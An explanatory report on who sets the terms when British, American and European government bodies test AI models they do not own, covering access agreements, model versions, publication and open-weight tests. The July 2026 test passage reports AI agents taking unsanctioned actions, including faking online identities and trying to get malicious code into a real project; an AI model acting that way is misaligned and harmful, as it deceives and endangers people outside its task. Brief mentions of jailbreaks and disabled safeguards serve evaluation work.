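# Who controls the test protocol when governments evaluate AI models they do not own

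## What a test protocol decides, and which governments test AI models

Since 2023 governments have tested advanced AI models for what they can do, in hacking or biology for example, and how well their protections hold. Private companies own most of these models and run them on their own computers, so a government usually needs a company's cooperation to test them. On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI could not buy the model or open an account without Anthropic's consent, and it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach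 Needs a Second Act* (2026). If Anthropic had agreed, its terms could still have limited what AISI could publish.

A test protocol specifies which model the testers get, what they may do with it, which tasks they give it, how much effort they put in, what environment they use, who sees the result and who may publish it. A finding holds only for the protocol that produced it, so readers have reason to ask who set that protocol. For example, testers who get three days with a filtered model may report that it gives a hacker little help, but the same testers may report the opposite after a month with an unfiltered copy.

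### Why a closed model is unlike a product on a shelf

An inspector with doubts about a toaster can buy one anonymously in a shop, run it in a laboratory until it fails, and keep what is left as evidence. The manufacturer may not learn of the test until the report comes out.

This is possible with an AI model only if its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model. A closed model stays on systems that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through a chat product or a programming interface, sending text in and getting text back.

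Before release, the model is not on sale. After release, an ordinary account does not give the tester the bare model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded paper from a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained network) from the system, which adds an interface, data connections and safety filters. The filters are part of the model's safeguards, which also include training and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. If a tester with an ordinary account asks for working attack code and is refused, they often cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. Government testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy without some or all of these protections.

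The tester also cannot keep a sample of the model. The developer can change the model or its filters from one week to the next, and it can see which account is sending questions and what they are. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed guarantees against logging as one way to protect the integrity of its tests, presumably because a developer that stored the questions could train its next model on them.

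By contrast, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could download two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and run them itself. It found that they perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap is narrowing, but a government that tested only models it could download would still encounter each new capability some months late.

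### Seven decisions

A test protocol consists of seven decisions. A contract between a government and a developer can settle any of them in either side's favour. Whoever runs the machines tends to make any decisions the contract doesn't cover, but testers write their own questions regardless of the contract.

| Decision | What it settles | What the developer controls if the contract is silent |
|---|---|---|
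| Authority to test | Whether the government may test at all | Whether to say yes, and whether to say yes again for the next model |
| Version and timing | Which copy of the model, how finished, how long before release | The copy it hands over, the start date and the launch date |
| Depth of access | Text in and out only, or also safeguards off, further training, a look at the weights | Everything beyond an ordinary account |
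| Tasks and effort | Which questions, how many attempts, how much computing | Usage limits, and any advice on getting the best out of the model |
| Environment | Where the test runs, with which tools, with or without the internet | The servers that run the model and the logs they keep |
| Publication | Who reads the report first and who may print it | Its own summary of the test, and whatever its standard terms keep confidential |
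| Consequences | What happens after a worrying result | Whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway |

The row on tasks and effort includes elicitation, which takes a good deal of work. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, so that a low score reflects the model and not a poorly run test. In its 2024 account, AISI said its testers reword prompts, adjust settings such as how much the answers vary, and give the model extra training on the kind of task being tested. They also find ways round its safeguards and build "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools or queries it repeatedly. Even so, the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a determined attacker might get out of a model. It has since found that the measured capability of an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps,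 changes when the cap on its computing is raised.

The decisions also depend on one another. Testers cannot train the model further unless the developer has given them access to that function, and more effort cannot make up for a usage limit that stops the test after an hour. A contract may let the tester choose tasks freely yet contain an access clause that determines how much those tasks can reveal.

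A test that AISI ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 illustrates how much such settings shape a result. The institute gave hacking tasks and internet access to agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that catch hacking requests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and systems outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The figures are a poor guide to what ordinary customers will see, because customers get the filters. But without internet access, the test could not have recorded an agent approaching a real maintainer.

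Even a generous contract may leave some choices with the developer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that AI companies take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no one compels them to disclose these as decisions. She is writing about European enforcement, where the regulator has to judge a company partly by the company's own definitions, but her argument also applies to the last row of the table. If the developer alone has defined what counts as a worrying result, a government can run the whole test on its own terms and still have no say in whether the result is worrying.

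Companies have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. Hurel and colleagues stress that such access exposes some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the industry. If someone steals a copy of the weights, the company has no way to undo the leak.

### Which governments test, and with what standing

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The department's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes it as "not a regulator", gives it no responsibility for release decisions, and rules out certifying any system as safe. AISI still became the best known of the government testers, and it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 by Hurel and colleagues' count. eWeek reported that the UK's AI minister,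 Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Less than two months later, Mythos 5.1 launched without AISI's involvement.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Voluntary testing can therefore give governments much more access than paying customers get.

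CAISI also convenes a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which specialists from other agencies advise on its tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates it to November 2024. Its founding members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. People from those agencies may also join the evaluations, so a developer that signs with CAISI may be giving people outside that civilian office access to its model.

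Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives a separate role to one TRAINS member, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US signals intelligence agency. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to a covered model.

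The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access by law, unlike AISI, CAISI and the NSA. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require documents, obtain general-purpose models for evaluation and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

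The main dates, the earliest from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and the next from MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, are these:

- November 2023: at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 11 countries and the leading developers agree to collaborate on safety evaluations.
- August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announces its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
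- June 2025: the Commerce Department turns that institute into CAISI.
- May 2026: CAISI announces three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.

### Veto, consultation and possession

Someone who complains that a company "controls" a government test may mean that the company has a veto, has a right to be consulted, or simply possesses the model. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about another.

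A developer can veto publication if its contract forbids any report without its approval. Governments have few vetoes over the release of models. AISI's founding paper says it has no such veto. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The EU AI Office comes closest to having a veto, through its power to require corrective measures.

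A right to be consulted is weaker, because it guarantees only a hearing before somebody else decides. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, says the AI Office may evaluate a model "after consulting the Board", a body of representatives from the member states. The Office can go ahead even if the Board objects.

Under the American order, the NSA director designates covered models in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, a consulting role in designing the benchmark, but does not guarantee it a say in which models are designated, even though the department's CAISI has conducted more than 40 evaluations.

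A developer needs no special right to delay, narrow or end a test of its model. It holds the weights and runs the servers, so it can do any of these by doing nothing. Others can also delay a test without having a veto over it, if the developer is willing to wait. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, a request it withdrew in October. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request.

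A legal right to test weakens this kind of control but does not remove it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared on 10 September, about five weeks after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. Part of the delay came before the Office could enforce anything, so it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a formal demand. The threat of a fine makes refusal expensive, but the company still has to turn on access, and a test that starts late or runs on the wrong copy may be of little use even if a penalty follows.

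Accounts of a dispute often leave unclear which kind of control was involved. On 30 November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne said to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company. In Byrne's transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he does not say what gave the company the right to do so. If a contract let Anthropic remove passages, the evaluator could negotiate a better contract next time. If the company was entitled only to comment, the evaluator could have published the passages anyway. If the passages drew on records that only Anthropic held, a ban on redaction might have led the company to share less with the evaluator.

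## What entitles a government to test

A government with no legal right to test a model has to accept most of the terms attached to access. Governments get access by four routes: a voluntary agreement with the developer, an executive order that sets up a voluntary procedure, a statute that compels access, or the public release of the weights, after which they need no permission. British and American testers rely mainly on agreements, which are legally the weakest of the four but have given them access to models before release. Public weights cannot provide pre-release access, and European law may not either.

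### What the voluntary agreements promise

In 2025 AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each memorandum has a few lines about AISI, but most of the text covers other subjects, such as AI in public services, data centres and scientific research.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, the two sides agree to continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, lists what cooperation "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December,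 mentions access. It runs for 36 months and states that the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It does not specify whether the access comes before release or over whom AISI has priority.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which allows separate contracts on access and confidentiality. If AISI has signed such contracts, they contain the terms that govern a test, and those terms are not public.

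DSIT also uses the same memoranda to attract the companies as suppliers and investors. Google DeepMind is to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government sets aside for data centres. A ministry that wants a company's investment may hesitate to press it over test terms. The memoranda rule out any effect on procurement decisions, which protects rival bidders but does not strengthen AISI's bargaining position.

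The American agreements go further, at least in the government's summaries. In August 2024 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up access to their major new models before and after public release. According to NIST, the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. Both announcements are press releases that omit the agreements' wording. The table compares the published terms with the seven decisions in a test protocol.

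| Decision | UK memoranda of 2025 | CAISI agreements, as NIST announced them |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to test | "Priority technical access" from Google DeepMind; research or information-sharing with the other two | Access to major new models (2024); evaluations and other research (2026) |
| Version and timing | Unstated | Before and after release, with no number of days and no stage of training |
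| Depth of access | Unstated | Developers "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard versions, which describes a habit and may not be a duty |
| Tasks and effort | Unstated | National security capabilities and risks, with nothing on who picks the tasks |
| Environment | Unstated | Classified settings possible |
| Publication | Unstated | Unstated |
| Consequences | Anthropic and OpenAI will work with the government to mitigate risks | Feedback to the company, which may improve its product voluntarily |

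Loose terms have advantages, but they can leave a government with little to rely on if a company becomes less willing to cooperate. NIST presents the flexibility of the 2026 agreements as a way to keep up with fast-moving technology, and a detailed access list from 2024 would barely cover the AI agents that CAISI has to test now. A company may also do more informally than its lawyers would let it sign. But when Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, it broke no term in the published memorandum, because the memorandum did not commit it to a test of any model.

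The government side can change terms too. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the 2024 summary may no longer describe what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed. One visible difference is that in 2024 the US institute planned to give the two companies safety feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart, whereas the 2026 announcement does not mention Britain.

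That announcement came out on 5 May, but by the afternoon of 11 May its link on the Commerce Department's website led to an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A source told Axios that CAISI staff had been ordered to take the page down and given no explanation. The White House and the Commerce Department would not say on the record whether the programme was continuing. The text survives in a bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported the removal alongside a dispute over whether advanced testing belonged in the Commerce Department or on the national security side of government. Three weeks later, the president's order gave the leading role to the national security side.

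### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order requires three officials to build the new procedure. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The section does not name CAISI. It sets a 60-day deadline, which falls on 1 August 2026 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

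Clause 3(a) directs these officials to develop the classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model qualifies without learning why. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know the threshold in advance, and that the criteria bypass the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It also expects problems for foreign developers, whose own governments may object if they give a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

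Clause 3(b) describes the voluntary framework as a list of things developers "would be able to" do. They can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

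The choice of partners gives companies a commercial reason to take part, though it has little to do with testing. Ropes & Gray expects that early access to the strongest models could create a tiered market. A developer that wants its best customers in the top tier has an interest in being involved when officials choose the partners.

Clause 3(c) bars mandatory licensing and preclearance only under Section 3, so an agency cannot cite that section as its legal basis for stopping a release. The clause does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, and clause 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

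Under clause 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its employees. If officials kept a model for longer than 30 days or let its details leak, the company could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or another law. A company that opts in therefore needs its protections in a separate document. The order does not specify who may publish a result or what should follow a bad one.

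### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios could not find out what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with a small group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. As of 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News.

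What outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* cites them as saying that it applies only to closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk, so the officials who apply those terms can widen or narrow the category from one model to the next. It is also unclear how this description fits the order, which bases the test on a score on the classified benchmark and does not distinguish between closed and open models. If the sources are right, a model could pass the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework because anyone can download it.

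The sources also said that a range of administration officials would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge, and that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review. The framework would probably not cover companies with less advanced systems.

The exclusion of open models leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most. Testers can still download these models once the weights are out, so they lose only the chance to see them earlier, which a Chinese company might not have offered the NSA in any case. Some American developers of open models don't know whether they could submit a model at all, and they fear that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved.

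The White House has given little account of why the rules are secret. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, which reported that only companies in the process would get the details and noted that the order does not require publication. There is a reasonable case for hiding part of the framework, since a published threshold could show a rival state what the NSA can measure, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. But that case concerns the benchmark, which the order already classifies, and is much weaker for hiding who reviews a model, how long they may keep it or how a firm becomes a trusted partner. Trade secrets might justify withholding one company's contract, but hardly the rules that apply to every participating company.

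The framework's critics want different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules, called it a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public, and argued that it cannot work if only those companies know what it says. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, by contrast called it a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The Next Web likewise described it as a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. An article carried by the AI Now Institute concluded from the leaks that the framework misses many of the core concerns about AI safety. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right has called for publication. Publication would at least let the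 two camps argue about the same text. Thierer's charge depends on what happens to a company that refuses, which outsiders cannot look up.

### Whether companies can really refuse

In Britain, developers can refuse government testing, as Anthropic showed with Mythos 5.1. The American case is harder to judge because the federal government has more ways to penalize a refusal.

Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care, which courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. After a serious incident, a plaintiff could ask why the company had skipped a review that its competitors accepted. Companies that stay out may also face informal pressure. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial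 federal oversight. These are predictions by law firms, whose clients pay them to anticipate risks, and neither firm cites a company that has suffered for staying out.

The administration's conduct is better evidence, because in two cases officials tried to influence who received a model without relying on any published procedure. In spring 2026, weeks before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Mythos Preview model to about 70 more organisations. It cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, and Anthropic reportedly complied. A developer that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill on other matters, has reason to listen to such objections and requests.

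Self-interest also explains why the companies agreed. Those included learned the rules before their competitors and got a chance to influence the list of trusted partners. Many of the complaints come from firms that were left out, which suggests that the review is not only a burden. Nolan also records the opposite view: some observers think exclusion helps companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer regulatory obstacles.

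On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed another pledge after a roundtable with President Trump. The pledge has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. That counts against the theory of licensing by stealth, although few chief executives would find it easy to refuse a president in person.

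The American arrangements are voluntary in law, but probably less so in practice for the few companies that Washington cares about most. If a leading developer openly declined a review, that would test how voluntary they are. The freedom to refuse also affects the findings, because a developer that can walk away can bargain over how thoroughly testers examine its model and what they may publish.

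### What a statute adds

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models to provide the documentation they must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before a formal request is sent. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as well as the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

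Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, including members of that panel, and they must be independent of any AI provider. The developer therefore has no right to choose who tests its model.

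The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the programming interface that paying customers use. The article does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes them, and a developer could argue that legislators who named source code would also have named weights if they had meant to include them. The Act leaves the arrangements for evaluations to later implementing rules, so the depth of access is still open to dispute even under a statute.

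A company that fails to give access can face the fine described earlier. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that Article 92 does not apply to a model it has yet to release. If that argument holds, the AI Office has no right to test unreleased models, which CAISI can test with the developer's consent. The AI Office's enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

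Other legislators have made different choices about who should run a compulsory test. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Britain has been weighing a statutory duty of pre-deployment testing, eWeek reported. Since most of the leading developers and their servers are in the United States, Britain's main leverage would be access to its own market.

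Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, Transformer reported on 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give those in a hurry their own reason to satisfy the testers. The FRONTIER Act would put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, according to Nolan. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency", which directly challenges the NSA's role.

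A confidential draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would give the government less authority. Evaluators would not need a licence, and officials could block a model only after demonstrating an imminent catastrophic risk in court. None of these texts is law.

### Open-weight models and the Kimi K3 assessment

The tester of an open-weight model chooses the copy, the tasks, the computing budget and the machines, and can publish without asking the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the institute ran without using the developers' own hosting services. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. They chose not to tune either model for the tasks, and they expect the scores to slightly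 understate what the models can do. The developer of a closed model might not have allowed tuning.

Testing a model whose weights are public costs little. One run of AISI's largest published exercise, a simulated attack on a company network, cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. The test can warn defenders, but it comes too late for the developer to fix the model before release. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

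The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 fits this route only partly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates, on 23 July. It attributes its small selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup". The testers therefore seem to have used a hosted version, though they do not say who hosted it or on what terms. The evidence is consistent with either an ordinary customer account or a special arrangement. AISI wrote that month that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

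The assessment used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks built on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones ranging from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

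The second test, "The Last Ones", is the simulated company network that AISI also used for the other open models. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
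| Tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. They also concluded, from one complete attack in ten attempts, that it can break into small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold in the network. That is thin evidence of how often it would succeed, since an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network was also easier than a real one, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through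 it built in deliberately.

The overall ranking has a similar weakness. Kimi K3's position in it is uncertain because the testers had only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench for that model, while for others they used many tasks from several areas of hacking. They combine results with a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. On their scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a one-in-eleven chance to an even one.

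Safeguards complicate the comparison further. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. The scores therefore compare what the models can do rather than what a customer would get, since the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on and may refuse where Kimi K3 would help. Switching them off required the American developers' cooperation. The two governments could test Kimi K3 without any published agreement with Moonshot, but to show how far behind it was, they needed access to closed models on terms the owners had granted.

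## Which version is handed over, when, and to which government first

Which version of a model government testers see depends largely on when their access begins. While a developer trains a model, it saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. It then trains the model further, adds safeguards and builds it into one or more products. The versions from these stages often share a name, but testers can get quite different results from them.

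### One name, several models

In spring 2026, after its pre-release test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that did better on its cyber ranges, the simulated networks that a model has to break into. Mythos Preview had earlier completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

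With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 about a quarter of the time, even if the two versions were equally capable. However, the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the versions differ, as does the research group Epoch AI. It describes an early internal checkpoint with hacking abilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a much stronger April version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch AI thinks some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because they had seen results from the early version.

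An early test can also overstate a risk. ITPro reported that Anthropic reduced the hacking abilities of another model, Opus 4.7. A checkpoint saved before that work might have scored higher than the model customers received.

With a near-final model, the weights may be almost settled while the safeguards are still changing. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with its hacking safeguards switched off. The model broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in all 12 runs. OpenAI published its system card for the model on 17 November. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)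 warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results are good evidence of what the model can do if OpenAI did not change the weights much before launch.

Even "the deployed model" can mean more than one thing. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI also offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests. A report that names only the underlying model could describe either version.

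| Version tested | What the test is good for | What may differ when customers get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Warning of new abilities while there is time to act | Abilities, after more training, and most of the safeguards |
| Near-final model | Estimating what the finished model can do | Safeguards, and sometimes the weights |
| Deployed system | Finding out what a customer or attacker can get from it | Later updates, and safeguards in other versions of the product |

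### What testers can ask for

A government that wants its findings to stay meaningful could ask for a version identifier, notice of later changes and the right to retest.

The identifier would have to cover both the weights and the safeguards around them. For the weights, the developer could supply a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. If any number in the file changes, so does the hash. Testers who can only send text to the developer's servers cannot check the hash, but the developer would have committed itself to a particular file, and an auditor with deeper access could later compare that file with the released model. For the safeguards, the developer could list the version of each filter and any standing instructions given to the model.

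A duty to report every change would be unworkable if a company adjusts its filters from week to week. The contract could limit notice to further training and changes to the safeguards the testers examined. It would also need an end date, since a finding from November may be of little use by the following summer, even if the developer has reported each change.

The case for a right to retest comes from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks OpenAI had verified. AISI could not check this because of what one account calls a configuration issue. Transformer's *GPT-5.5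 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

Transformer also acknowledged that the fix may have been sound and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts, but the testers who had broken the safeguards never got a proper second try. A retest right would have helped only if it required OpenAI to supply a working copy of the final configuration before launch. Developers would probably resist an open-ended right, since it could hold up a release indefinitely. They might accept a retest that lasts a few days and covers only the faults already found.

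### Up to 30 days

The length of the American testing window was negotiated. A draft of Executive Order 14409 provided for 90 days, and developers reportedly wanted 14. The signed order allows "up to 30 days", so a developer that offers one week complies. The window also ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch.

At the White House meetings in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, Axios reported. Later submission makes the government less likely to test an outdated checkpoint, as it did with Mythos Preview. But testing may then reveal a serious fault after the developer has set a launch date and told its customers.

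The calendar below shows what could fit into the full 30 days. Every duration in it is an illustrative assumption.

| Days | Work | Assumed length (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Set-up: secure storage, accounts, logging, checking the version | 4 days |
| 5–14 | Tests | 10 days |
| 15–18 | Analysis and a first report to the developer | 4 days |
| 19–25 | The developer's fixes | 7 days |
| 26–29 | Retest | 4 days |
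| 30 | Final report | 1 day |

The schedule has room for one round of fixes and no delays. Set-up could easily overrun, because Axios' sources said the framework requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model. If set-up took eight days instead of four, there would be no time for the retest, and the government would be in the same position as AISI was with GPT-5.5.

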